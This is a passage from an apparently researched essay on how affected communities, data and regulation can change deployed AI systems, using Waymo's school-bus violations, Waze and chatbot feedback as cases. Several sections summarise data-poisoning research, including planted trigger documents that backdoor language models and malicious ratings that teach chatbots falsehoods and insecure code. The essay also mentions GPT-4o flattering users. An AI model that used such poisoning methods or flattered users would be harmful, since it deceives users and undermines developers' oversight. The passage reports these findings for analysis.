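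OpenAI revised the Spec again in October 2026. It reorganised the document around five values and retired most of the detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz compared the new version with the previous one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. This similarity makes it more likely, but not certain, that the clarification on political content survived, at least in substance.

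Even if every word survived, ChatGPT's behaviour might not have changed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The company does not appear to have published a comparison of its models' political writing before and after the clarification. A simple comparison would involve asking each model for speeches supporting a range of candidates and counting the refusals.

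OpenAI said in *Our approach to the Model Spec* in March 2026 that it was still investing in collective alignment, and in October it asked the public where they disagreed with the new Spec. People who respond to an open invitation are likely to be more interested in AI than most, so their views would complement those of a recruited sample but not replace them.

### A representative sample and the people a fault affects

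A representative sample of users can still miss everyone harmed by a rare fault. If a fault seriously harms one in every 1,000 people who use a chatbot, a random sample of 1,000 users would include one of them on average, but would include none about 37% of the time (0.999^1000).

The scoring method in Collective Constitutional AI would not necessarily protect such people either. It protects groups of participants who vote alike across many statements, but blind people, for example, may disagree with one another about most things. If they made up 5% of each voting group and all opposed a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would score 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. It would then enter the constitution, because the cut-off is far lower, at 0.723.

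People do consider the needs of others when asked. The American sample supported a principle about disability, and OpenAI's participants cared about hints of suicidal intent. But rules written out of goodwill tend to be general. The American rule is that answers should be "adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". A blind user could add that her screen reader garbles wide tables, a fault that a developer can reproduce and fix.

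The choice of questions also matters. One of OpenAI's prompts asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. On average, about 17 people considered each prompt, so the group for this one may have included nobody who had lived in Senegal, let alone a woman in a polygynous marriage. Some participants wanted the chatbot to discuss the drawbacks for women, and others wanted it to leave out moral commentary. Averaging their ratings can't replace asking the women concerned.

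A broad sample is better for deciding a chatbot's default behavior, such as whether it should volunteer political opinions, because that behavior affects nearly everyone who uses it and a campaign group might push its own view. For a specific fault, a developer would do better to recruit people who have experienced it and anyone else it harms.

A consultation on general rules would probably not have prevented GPT-4o's flattery. The Model Spec already included a rule against flattering people, so participants who asked for an honest chatbot would have been asking for a rule that existed. OpenAI needed a test that could detect the flattery, and people whose delusions or impulsive plans a chatbot had encouraged could have supplied realistic conversations for that test.

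## How much data a group needs to supply

A person whose delusions were encouraged by a chatbot may have only a few conversations to give its developer, and Austin's school district lent Waymo seven buses for four hours. Whether such a small contribution can change a model depends on its volume (how many recordings or labels it contains) and its coverage (how many different situations they show). A group can have many recordings or labels that cover very few situations.

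### What a parking lot can include

Suppose each of Waymo's two cars saved ten images a second from one camera. In four hours they would collect 288,000 images, but a car facing a parked bus for a minute would save 600 nearly identical ones.

We can estimate coverage by listing the ways encounters with a stopped bus differ. The counts below are illustrative, except the count of seven buses.

| What varies | On the street | In the parking lot |
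|---|---|---|
| Bus model | 7 | 7 |
| Distance | 5 | 5 |
| Viewing angle | 6 | 6 |
| Light (noon, low sun, dusk, dark) | 4 | 1 |
| Obstruction (none, parked van, tree, moving lorry) | 4 | 1 |
| Surroundings (empty road, cars waiting, cars passing the bus, children crossing) | 4 | 1 |
| Combinations | 13,440 | 210 |

The street has 7 × 5 × 6 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 13,440 possible combinations, and the parking lot could include 210 of them, or about 1.6%. Two cars working for four hours would have just over two minutes for each, so they would have to work efficiently to record all 210. The 288,000 images would then show each of those combinations about 1,370 times and include none of the other 13,230.

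Waymo may have done somewhat better than this. If it recorded in two kinds of daylight, for example, the share would double to about 3%. But the table leaves out a difference between day and night. According to Koopman, the stop signs on the buses have their own flashing red lights after dark, so a bus gives a signal then that it doesn't give at noon. The table also leaves out recordings of each scene with the bus's lights off, which Waymo would need because a model might otherwise learn to stop for every parked bus.

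A model does not have to be trained on every combination. If it has learned what a half-hidden bus looks like at noon and what a fully visible bus looks like at dusk, it may recognise a half-hidden bus at dusk. In the best case, the training data would need to include each of the 30 values in the table only once. Seven street recordings could include them all, with a different bus in each and the other conditions varied. The parking lot's 210 combinations include only 21 of the 30 values.

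Seven recordings would be far too few to train on, because the model couldn't learn from them which of their many differences mattered. But a few hundred recordings from ordinary bus routes might well be more useful for training than 288,000 images from the lot.

The district's enforcement cameras already show where drivers went wrong and what was happening around them, so their clips can guide what those recordings should include. Waymo could use the clips to find which situations are common in Austin, then look for similar scenes in its own driving records. Its cars encounter thousands of school buses a week, so it may already have most of the recordings it needs.

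### When the street differs from the lot

The difference between the lot and the street is a distribution shift, and more recordings from the lot can't remove it. Suppose a model detects a bus's flashing lights 99% of the time when its view is clear and 80% of the time when something hides part of the bus. In the lot, where every view is clear, it misses 1% of buses. If something partly hides 30% of the buses on real routes, the miss rate there is:

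0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7%

Even if thousands more clear recordings made the model perfect in clear views, it would still miss 6% of buses on the street. A smaller set of recordings of half-hidden buses would cut the overall miss rate to 3.7% if it raised detection in those cases from 80% to 90%.

The correct response can also differ between the two places. An open lot has no divided roads, so a model trained only there might not learn that Texas drivers can pass a bus that is on the other side of a divided road.

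Waymo said the bus's lights and stop sign were out of view in the Atlanta incident, so reading the lights better might not have helped. The car would have had to work out from the bus's position and the children getting off that it should wait.

### The collective action bound

The rest of the training set can also outweigh outside data. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how large a group must be to influence a model that learns from everyone's data, in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*. In their theory, the group's members use a platform and can change the data they give it, such as the résumés on a freelancing site that a classifier uses to label people's skills.

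The members agree to add the same signal to their résumés, such as an unusual formatting mark, and to pair it with a label they want, such as "web developer". The company trains its classifier on their résumés mixed with everyone else's. Hardt and colleagues prove a lower limit on the group's success:

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ − ε / (1 − ε)

- S(α) is the success rate, meaning the chance that the classifier gives the chosen label to a random person's résumé once it carries the mark.
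- α (alpha) is the group's share of the data.
- ξ (xi) measures how distinctive the signal is. It is the share of ordinary résumés that already carry the mark, so a lower value means a more distinctive signal.
- Δ (delta) is the strength of the competing evidence. It is the largest lead in probability that any other label has over the group's label on ordinary résumés with the mark.
- ε (epsilon) is the learner's error. It measures how far the actual data is from data on which the company's classifier would be the best possible one.

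Suppose 1,000 of a site's 100,000 freelancers join the group, so α is 0.01. One in every 1,000 ordinary résumés already has the mark (ξ = 0.001), another label leads by 0.8 on those résumés, and the learner's error is 0.02. Then:

S ≥ 1 − 99 × 0.8 × 0.001 − 0.02 / 0.98 ≈ 0.90

The group can therefore count on success at least 90% of the time with 1% of the data. This works because 1,000 marked résumés come from the group and only about 99 from everyone else, so the classifier learns what the mark means mainly from the group. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) note in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* that the last term becomes 2ε when the error is a distance between datasets, as it is here, which lowers the guarantee to 88%.

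The result depends heavily on the mark being rare. If 1% of ordinary résumés already had it, the guarantee would drop to 19%, and at 2% there would be no guarantee. For a feature found in 20% of ordinary résumés, the group would need about two thirds of all the data to guarantee 90% success. It might succeed with less, because the formula gives only a minimum success rate.

Outside groups also seldom control the labels. Austin's school district can't write Waymo's labels, and Meta's reviewers decide whether a reported post broke the rules. Hardt and colleagues give a separate bound for members who can change only their text, and so add the mark only to résumés that already have the desired label. That bound depends on how often the label already occurs. If the classifier's data gave every kind of résumé at least a 10% chance of having the label, the guarantee in the example would fall from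 90% to about 8%.

The theory also assumes the company's classifier is close to the best possible one. *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* (2024) points out that the results therefore don't carry over directly to the training methods companies use.

### Freelancers' résumés and fans' playlists

To test the theory, Hardt and colleagues used 29,783 résumés from a real freelancing platform and trained a small language model more than 2,000 times to predict each person's skills. They reliably controlled the model's predictions by changing both the text and the labels of fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés, or under 0.5%.

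When they could change only the text, they needed about 10% of the résumés that already had the chosen label, or between 1% and 5% of the whole training set, depending on how common the label was. Even then, they could reliably get the label onto the model's list of skills but not to the top of it. Both methods worked better when the model had trained for longer, so more thorough training may not protect a company.

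The researchers measured success on résumés to which they had added the mark. A freelancer who had never heard of the plan would have gained nothing from it. Similarly, a child at a bus stop can't carry a secret mark that makes a car wait.

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated fans who each added one new song to a playlist so that a streaming service would recommend it to strangers. The researchers used a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed, and trained it on a million public Spotify playlists.

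The number of fans mattered less than where they put the song in their playlists. When about 200 fans chose its position based on how popular the neighbouring songs were, its share of recommendations was about 23 times the group's share of the playlists. When the same number put it in a fixed or random position, the model never recommended it. Random placement began to work for groups of 1,000 or more.

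At best, groups with as few as 60 playlists achieved a 25-fold amplification, and the song got 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that was equally common in the data. The absolute effect is still small, because 60 playlists in a million is 0.006%, and 25 times that would put the song in the recommendations for about 15 of every 10,000 listeners.

The campaign barely worsened other people's recommendations. Even when the fans controlled more than 3% of the playlists, fewer than 15% of the song's appearances displaced something relevant, and the losses did not fall on any particular artist. But the study used old playlists, not a live platform whose operator could notice the campaign and respond. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner also warn that popular artists, or one person with many playlists, could use the same methods.

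This is encouraging for outside groups because the fans changed what strangers heard without controlling the strangers' data. But the change was very small. The model had to recommend one more song in some situations, and an unwanted recommendation takes up only a few seconds of the listener's time.

### The 250-document result

A group's share of the data may not matter much if its signal is rare enough, according to an October 2025 study by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues studied attackers who plant documents in the text that language models learn from. The documents taught a model to produce nonsense whenever it saw a particular phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

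The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each model's training data. One hundred were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter models.

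Hardt and colleagues' formula helps explain this. If a phrase never occurs in ordinary text, ξ is zero and the term containing the group's share disappears. The company can add any amount of other data without counteracting what the model learns about the phrase from the planted documents. The formula does not explain why 250 documents worked and 100 didn't, because it assumes the company has unlimited data.

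Souly and colleagues also mention earlier evidence that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the greater amount of ordinary text in their training data. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) suggests that larger platforms may also be more vulnerable to organised groups. A community's examples may therefore still be useful even when the company has billions of others.

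The planted responses were very narrow. In a related experiment, a cue made the model switch from English to German, but similar-looking cues usually did not. Further training on ordinary text gradually weakened that response. A community's fix might fade too, unless the company kept the community's examples in later rounds of training.

### Why a repair takes more

250 recordings may not be enough to teach a robotaxi to behave properly around school buses. The planted phrase was the same string of characters every time, while a stopped bus looks different in each of the 13,440 combinations in the table. Even if each recording showed a different combination, 250 would cover less than 2% of them.

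A car's response also has to suit the situation, whereas the language models only had to produce some kind of nonsense. The car has to stop at a sensible distance from a school bus, wait until the stop arm folds away, check for children and then drive on, but not stop for one across a divided road. It must do this despite much competing evidence, because ordinary driving is full of stopped vans, lorries and city buses that a car may pass.

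The planted response didn't change the model's other behaviour because its cue almost never appeared elsewhere. A repair affects everyday situations, so it can easily harm the model's behaviour in similar ones, as when Luo and colleagues' model learned to brake indiscriminately.

Another of Hardt and colleagues' results is closer to a repair, because it covers a group that wants a model to ignore something. Wikipedia's editors, for example, wanted the damage model not to penalise people without accounts. Suppose that knowing whether an editor has an account changes the probability of the "damaging" label by an average of five percentage points. With the same learner's error as before, the group would need about 56% of the data to guarantee that the model ignored account status 90% of the time. The newer type of model that the ORES team tested was a far easier solution.

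Known repairs have also used far more than 250 examples. Tesla corrected 13,900 clips to help its software recognise parked cars, and one English Wikipedia model for detecting damaging edits used 19,445 labelled edits. Fewer examples might have been enough, but nobody reported how well a smaller set would have worked.

Some communities need to supply less data because theirs is already distinctive. Slurred speech from someone with ALS is rare in ordinary recordings, so a speech recogniser has little other evidence about how to transcribe it. That may be part of why 369 speakers were enough for large improvements in the Illinois competition. The recordings also had accurate transcripts and reasonable coverage of different voices.

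### Several groups at once

A company may receive examples from many communities, and those examples can conflict. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) set out a framework for studying two groups with different aims, and *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extended the theory to more than two groups.

In the freelancing example, suppose 800 other members use the same mark but want it to mean "database administrator". The classifier is then trained on 1,000 marked résumés labeled "web developer" and 800 labeled "database administrator", so the first group's lead shrinks to 200, before counting ordinary résumés. If the newcomers also wanted "web developer", there would be 1,800 marked résumés with that label. If they used a different mark, the groups would hardly affect each other.

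Battiloro and colleagues derived guarantees for this kind of contest and tested them on artificial data and US census data. A group that knows little about the others can still calculate its own guarantee, but it must assume the worst about them. Members may also follow the plan carelessly, and *Sync or Sink* (2025) provides bounds for that case.

Fire departments could run into this problem with hand signals. If crews in Austin and San Francisco used the same gesture for different commands, a model trained on both sets of recordings might learn only the command that appeared more often. More recordings from either city would only change which command that was. Labeling each recording with its city would let the model learn both.

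These theories fit affected communities imperfectly. Battiloro and colleagues' main results assume that a group's data looks like a random sample of everyone's until the members change it. But people with ALS or residents of one neighbourhood may organise because their data is different. The researchers show that the guarantees still hold if this assumption is relaxed, but weaken as the group's data becomes less typical.

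### Multiplying scarce examples

Simulation can produce many examples from a few real ones. A street recording has one distance, one viewing angle and one kind of obstruction, but software could redraw it with any of the seven buses, four kinds of light and four kinds of surroundings in the table, making 112 versions. There are 120 combinations of distance, angle and obstruction, so 120 real recordings, one of each combination, would be enough to generate all 13,440 versions.

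Engineers can also simulate scenes that would be dangerous to stage, such as the Austin violation in which a student was still in the road. They can move the student closer, hide the stop arm behind a lorry, or turn off the bus's lights to make a matching scene in which the car should drive on. They know the correct label for each scene because they built it. They can also let the model drive through the scene and see the results of its decisions. This method exposed collisions that Luo and colleagues' fixed test had missed.

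But 112 versions of one street are less useful than 112 real encounters, because they share the same road layout and any mistake in the original reconstruction appears in all of them. Simulated rain, glare or flashing lights may also differ from what a car's sensors would record on a real street, which creates another distribution shift. The company should therefore keep some real encounters out of training to check that the model's improvement carries over to real streets.

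A simulator also varies only what its engineers think to vary. A school bus driver could tell them that children sometimes run back for a dropped bag just as the stop arm folds. That one sentence might be more useful than another afternoon of recordings, although only Waymo could turn it into training scenes for its cars.

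## Who decides what enters training

A commercial developer chooses what data to collect, how to label it, what to train on and when to release the result. Almost all recordings, ratings and reports from outsiders can affect its AI only if it decides to use them. For example, a school bus driver's remark about dropped bags can affect how Waymo's cars drive only if someone at the company builds scenes from it and adds them to a training run. Developers have some good reasons to keep this control, including that people sometimes send false data on purpose.

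### From the feedback form to the release

A company's control over what enters training begins with the design of its feedback form. *Constraining Participation* (2024) examined the feedback features in ChatGPT and surveyed people about using them. Users had to send a prompt before they could rate anything, so a person harmed by somebody else's conversation had nothing to rate. Users also gave feedback individually and couldn't change it afterwards. Most commented on ChatGPT's performance, and fewer mentioned harmful, biased or misleading answers, although OpenAI had originally asked to hear about risks and harms. The interface may have changed since, but a thumbs-down button would still be a poor way for a group to make a shared complaint.

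The company also decides how to turn users' reactions into training labels. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes an experiment with Meta AI, a chatbot whose users can press and hold an answer to give it a "Love" reaction. About 0.1% of answers get one. Meta's researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions, labelling an answer 1 if it had received one and 0 if it hadn't. An answer therefore gets a 0 whether the user hated it, liked it without reacting, or never discovered the feature.

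The researchers combined this reward model with two others, one trained on expert annotators' judgements of helpfulness and one that penalised harmful answers. That was sensible, given how training on users' approval affected GPT-4o. But the people tapping "Love" had no say in how much their taps would count relative to the annotators' judgements.

Companies seldom report what they used in training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 disclosure criteria. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Both the criteria and the list of companies had changed, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable, but most companies scored in both years did worse. IBM scored 95, which suggests that the others could disclose much more. One of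 the criteria is whether a company offers a way to send feedback and summarises the main kinds it receives. A company could meet this criterion without revealing whether it had trained on any of that feedback.

### Why companies keep control

Footage from Austin's bus cameras shows children boarding at their regular stops. If the school district handed it over for training, Waymo would have to protect it, and a parent who objected later couldn't easily have its influence removed from a model already trained on it. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) point out that language models have memorised and leaked private information, and that some image datasets have contained illegal material. A developer that accepts files from strangers has to check them for private information and illegal material.

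The developer also has to answer for the result. If a fire department mislabels a hand signal and a car then drives into a hose, the public will blame the car's maker. Even accurate outside data can do harm. Luo and colleagues' model learned to brake everywhere after training on scenes with hidden pedestrians.

Liability can discourage cooperation in another way. Suresh and colleagues argue that partnering with an advocacy group exposes a company to public criticism and federal enforcement, since the group may learn about faults the company would prefer to handle privately. They add that when companies aren't legally responsible for the harm their products cause, they have little reason to work with the people harmed. Stronger liability might therefore make a company more eager to find faults but more reluctant to let outsiders learn of them.

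Trade secrets are also an obstacle, because a list of the scenes a robotaxi handles badly would be useful to a rival. Groves and colleagues interviewed 12 people, most of them working in commercial AI labs, for *Going public* (2023). One suggested that even publishing how a lab consults the public could give away intellectual property. Others described more ordinary obstacles, such as cost, a shortage of staff who had worked with community groups, and nobody being clearly responsible for the work.

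Finally, communities disagree with each other. Residents of a quiet street may want a navigation app to keep commuters away, but the commuters want the shortcut, and people on the next street don't want the diverted cars.

### False reports to Waze

Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, combines its maps with live data from its users' phones. In 2016, roadworks sent several hundred extra cars an hour down Timothy Connor's street in Takoma Park, Maryland, although the official detour was several blocks away. The Daily Herald's *Traffic-weary homeowners and Waze are at war, again*, a reprint of a Washington Post story, describes how residents responded.

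Connor first complained to the town's police and public works departments, and he and his neighbours put up "No Through Traffic" signs. Their city councilman phoned Google and used its apps' feedback feature to point out the official detour, but the cars kept coming. Connor then joined Waze and falsely reported a crash, speed trap or other blockage every rush hour. The reports "didn't do much", he said, and Waze threw him off within two weeks. In Los Angeles, groups of neighbours filed matching false reports to make them more believable.

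Waze could detect when the person reporting a jam wasn't moving, so homeowners would have had to drive round the block to make their reports credible. It could also compare reports with data from other drivers. Waze spokeswoman Julie Mossler told Gizmodo that if ten homeowners reported an incident, the next ten people driving past would cancel it out.

Waze's checks stopped an annoyed resident, but a skilled attacker could get past them. Security researchers had already shown in *Exploiting Social Navigation* (2015) that they could fake traffic jams on Waze and strongly influence its routes. A reader commenting on security expert Schneier's blog post about the story, *Waze Data Poisoning* (2016), also noticed that a successful false report would send drivers elsewhere, leaving nobody to contradict it.

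Connor's reports fed a live map and didn't train a model, but Waze had to decide whom to believe, as a company choosing training data does. It believed the drivers, who were right that the street was open. They also gained from using it, and their phones recorded nothing about whether a child could safely cross. Although Connor's reports were false, his complaint was true, and Waze gave him no effective way to submit it. After the roadworks ended, his street still had three or four times as much traffic as before.

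Portland, Oregon, had more success with a street it had redesigned for cyclists. The city put barrels on some stretches to keep through-traffic out, and the navigation apps soon adjusted. Waze had no reason to reject this information, because the street really had changed. But residents can't close a street without the city's help.

### Corrupting a chatbot with ratings

Learning from user ratings may make a chatbot easier to mislead. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what one dishonest user could do just by sending prompts and rating the answers. With a few hundred ratings that rewarded false answers, they taught models to describe an invented animal as real, repeat fake financial news and write insecure code. The models did about as well as before on a general knowledge test, so a company relying on such a test would have missed the change.

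The researchers used small, publicly available models, not a live product. In the experiment on invented facts, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were malicious, a far larger share than one person could supply to a popular chatbot. A company could also limit how much any one user's ratings count. But Souly and colleagues' work on planted documents suggests that the number of bad examples can matter more than their share, so having millions of honest users may not fully protect a chatbot.

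Waze also had the advantage that many drivers pass the same spot and can contradict a false report. Few chatbot users will ever rate an answer about the same obscure subject, yet obscure subjects are where a community's knowledge is most useful. If a group of patients all marked down a false claim about their rare disease, their ratings would look much like an organised attack, and a filter designed to block attacks could easily discard them. The company would need other evidence to tell the two apart, such as a medical source or a check on who the patients are.

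### The criticism from participatory AI research

Some researchers object that companies already take plenty from the public and share almost no control in return. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes much of what the public contributes as unpaid work. A person who picks out traffic lights to prove they aren't a robot, or who drives with Google Maps open, produces data that improves someone else's product. The paper recommends asking for consent, letting people opt out and paying those who take part.

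Sloane and colleagues also warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation consults people for show. For example, when cities require a public workshop before granting a permit, experts may hold one and ignore what they hear. An interviewee in *Going public* gave a good example of the practice, recalling being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants, though this is only one person's account.

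Payment alone would not address the concerns in *Power to the People*, by Abeba Birhane and six co-authors, most of whom worked at Google or its AI lab DeepMind. They compare some participation to British colonial rule in Africa, which worked through local chiefs and so appeared to have local consent. Their modern example is Masakhane, a volunteer project in which more than 400 people from over 20 countries worked on machine translation for African languages. Participants chose their own roles and voted on agendas, so the project shared power well. But companies with far more computing power can use the results, and may profit more than the people who speak the languages. *Power to the People* also argues that a company's consultation can't replace democratic lawmaking on matters of serious public concern.

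*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado et al., 2023) reviewed 80 research projects that had used participatory methods to design AI systems. All 80 let participants influence the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model itself, through its type, inputs, training objective or the threshold at which it acts. Of the 68 projects that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 did so only once. No project let participants decide against using AI, though this was almost inevitable because the review covered only projects that were building AI systems. One practitioner told the researchers that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing.

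Suresh and colleagues think that general-purpose models make the problem worse. A teacher can judge whether a tutoring program would suit her classroom, but she has much less basis for telling a developer whether a chatbot should prioritize being respectful or conveying clear intentions. They call the resulting limit on participation a "participatory ceiling", and suggest that communities work on versions of a model adapted to one field. For instance, patient groups could pool recordings of different accents to fine-tune a medical transcription model, and each clinic could then decide whether to use it.

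That example is hypothetical, and the adapted model would inherit faults from the general one. The ceiling may be a little higher than they suggest. When Anthropic trained a general-purpose model on rules from the American public, the model's social bias fell in every category tested. But Anthropic ran the experiment and decided what to do with the result, which supports their point about control.

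*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), the most recent count, maps 131 projects where affected people, their representatives or frontline staff had a documented way to influence decisions about an AI system. Many projects involved them at more than one stage.

| Stage | Projects involving participants |
|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Data collection | 37 |
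| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Model training | 16 |
| Model development | 9 |

Participants had a role in training in about 12% of the projects. Mushkani warns that the collection is not a census. The searches were mainly in English and German, and the collection concentrates on public, civic and humanitarian projects. Commercial developers have more reasons to refuse participants this role, so the share among their products is probably lower.

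### Contracts, data trusts and licences

Austin's school district could have asked Waymo to sign an agreement before lending it the buses. The agreement might have required Waymo to report within six months whether it had trained on the recordings, which software release used them and how the cars' performance had changed. A court could have enforced those promises. But Waymo might have refused to sign, since it could have hired buses elsewhere or searched its own driving records.

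Groups with scarcer data have more bargaining power. Five technology companies paid for the Speech Accessibility Project's recordings, but none appears to have published evidence that the recordings improved a released product.

A data trust is an independent body that holds data for the people who supplied it and decides who may use it. *The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) suggests local trusts as a way to share control over data. A trust can set licence conditions for companies that want its data, but those conditions don't bind a company that gets similar data elsewhere. UbuntuAI, a proposal that Suresh and colleagues describe, would license a collection of African artists' work and pay the artists, but it was still exploratory in 2024. The Māori broadcaster Te Hiku has used control over its data to build its own speech recogniser, not to change anyone else's.

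Somebody also has to run the trust. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (Hall, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes building World Wide Dishes, a collection of pictures and descriptions of food from cultures poorly represented online. The project depended on "community ambassadors", who won people's trust, helped them take part and explained local customs to the researchers. In workshops for *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025), one participant said monthly meetings would last only if the budget covered childcare and travel.

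### Coordinated flaw reporting

In software security, researchers who find a flaw often have a known place to report it, some legal protection and a chance of payment. Google paid such researchers $12 million in one year, according to the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*. The paper of the same name (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes similar arrangements for general-purpose AI. Companies would accept reports of many kinds of flaw, and a shared system would pass each report to everyone it might concern, because a flaw in one company's model often appears in others.

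The proposal includes a "safe harbor", a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test a product in good faith. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) explains that many terms of service could be read as banning such tests because they prohibit, for example, "automatic data collection". A safe harbor would help a civil society group that wanted to send a chatbot hundreds of test questions.

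A company that made this promise would have to leave honest testers alone, but it wouldn't have to fix what they found. The proposed system is also too new to have a record of changing deployed products. It would help a community mainly by getting a clear, reproducible report to someone able to act on it.

### Withholding data

People can also pressure a company by refusing to supply data. *Data Leverage* (2020) defines data leverage as the influence the public has over companies because their technologies depend on the public's data. In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data. In "conscious data contribution", they give it to a competitor they prefer. Connor's false reports are an example of a third tactic, data poisoning.

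None of these can legally compel a company to act, and a data strike hurts a company only if it can't replace the data. If everyone on Connor's street had deleted Waze, data from one commuter trying the shortcut could still have revealed that it was open. A child at a bus stop supplies no data that Waymo would need to replace. Documented cases of a data strike changing how a deployed AI system behaves are hard to find.

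Copyright gives some people a stronger position. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over its use of their books. The settlement compensated them for past copying but didn't give them a say in how Claude answers questions. Most affected communities have no comparable legal claim, because copyright doesn't protect facts, such as the fact that a driveway is blocked.

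### Procurement and regulation

A public body that buys an AI system can set conditions before it pays. The Dutch city that used Avola for welfare decisions could have required the developer to answer every claimant's correction, and a hospital could let patients help decide whether to buy a transcription tool. Only customers have these powers, so they wouldn't have helped Austin, which doesn't buy Waymo's service. Mushkani also describes public registers in which Amsterdam and Helsinki list the algorithms they use and invite feedback, but listing an algorithm doesn't oblige anyone to change it.

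Regulators have the best record of changing deployed systems. California's DMV banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in November 2026, as Kelety reported. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images. These measures restrict a product or require a particular result, but they don't give the people who complained any control over training.

Governments could at least require companies to report what they do with outside data. So far, general transparency commitments have not led companies to disclose much more about training. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher on transparency than others, but mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

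A narrower rule might work better. If a company asked a public body or recognised community group for data and received it, the company would have to say by a fixed date whether it trained on the data, used it only for testing or discarded it, and why. It could still reject false, private or badly labelled material, and it wouldn't have to publish its training set. Under a six-month deadline, Austin's school district would have had an answer about its bus recordings by June 2026.

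## How anyone can tell whether the fix worked

Even if Waymo had told Austin's school district by June 2026 that it had trained on the bus recordings, the district would not have known whether the cars had become better at stopping for buses. To find out, someone has to count both the violations and the encounters in which a violation could have happened, over comparable periods before and after the change. They also have to test the cars in situations the engineers did not use for training, and repeat the tests after each later update. Austin has a good count of violations but very little of the other data needed.

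### What to count

Waymo and the district define the failure differently. The district counts every illegal pass that its police confirm. Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA covered cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus and then drove on too early. The November 2025 update could have fixed that fault completely while the district kept mailing citations for cars that never slowed down. A company that promises a fix should say beforehand which count it expects to fall.

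Encounters with stopped school buses are much harder for outsiders to count. Education Week reports an estimate that US drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year, but nobody can turn that into a rate without knowing how often drivers encounter a stopped bus. Waymo seems to have the figures for its own cars. It told NHTSA that its engineers had analysed "increased rates" of its cars passing buses in October 2025, and that its safety board had looked at rates for human drivers before deciding on the recall. It gave neither set of rates in its recall report.

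### The rule of three

Suppose a company reports that its updated cars encountered 500 stopped school buses and passed none of them illegally. Cars that fail on average once in every 500 encounters would still have a clean record about 37% of the time (0.998^500). A clean record therefore shows only that the failure rate is probably below some limit, not that it is zero.

If the chance of a violation at each encounter is p, the chance of n encounters in a row without one is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit is the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

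(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) After 500 clean encounters, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3/500, or 0.6%. To support a limit of one failure in 1,000, a company needs 3/0.001 = 3,000 clean encounters. With a single violation, it would need about 4,740 encounters in total.

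Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses each week. If the number is 3,000, the fleet could support a limit of one failure in 1,000 encounters after a single week without a violation. But that limit isn't demanding for a fleet this size, since it allows three violations a week. Supporting a limit of one in 100,000 would take 300,000 encounters without a violation, or 100 weeks of school.

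The rule works only if the encounters resemble those the cars will meet later. If just 30 of the 3,000 involved a half-hidden bus at dusk, the upper limit for that situation is 3/30, or 10%. The cars must also run the same software throughout, because a clean record with one version is weak evidence about the next.

### Austin before and after the update

Austin ISD reported an average of 1.5 violations a week in its letter of 20 November 2025. The district's *2025–2026 Calendar* has 23 school days, or 4.6 school weeks, from 21 November to 14 January, so at that rate the cameras would have caught about 6.9 more violations. The district's average is slightly too low because it includes holidays. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, the 19 violations happened between 19 August and 14 November, a period with 57 school days.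 At that rate, one every three school days, the expected number is 7.7.

There were six known violations in the later period, on 1, 11, 12 and 19 December and on 12 and 14 January. (The 12 December date comes from Particle.news' *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall*. The alternative, 13 December, was a Saturday.) The buses were parked for the holidays for much of that period, so anyone who used calendar weeks instead of school days would have expected almost 12 violations and wrongly concluded that the update had halved them.

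Six is fewer than 7.7, but chance could easily produce that gap. If violations happen independently and at a steady rate, the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events, gives these probabilities:

| Effect of the update | Expected violations | Chance of a result like Austin's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 36% chance of six or fewer |
| Violations halved | 3.8 | 19% chance of six or more |
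| Violations cut by 90% | 0.8 | About 1 in 7,000 chance of six or more |

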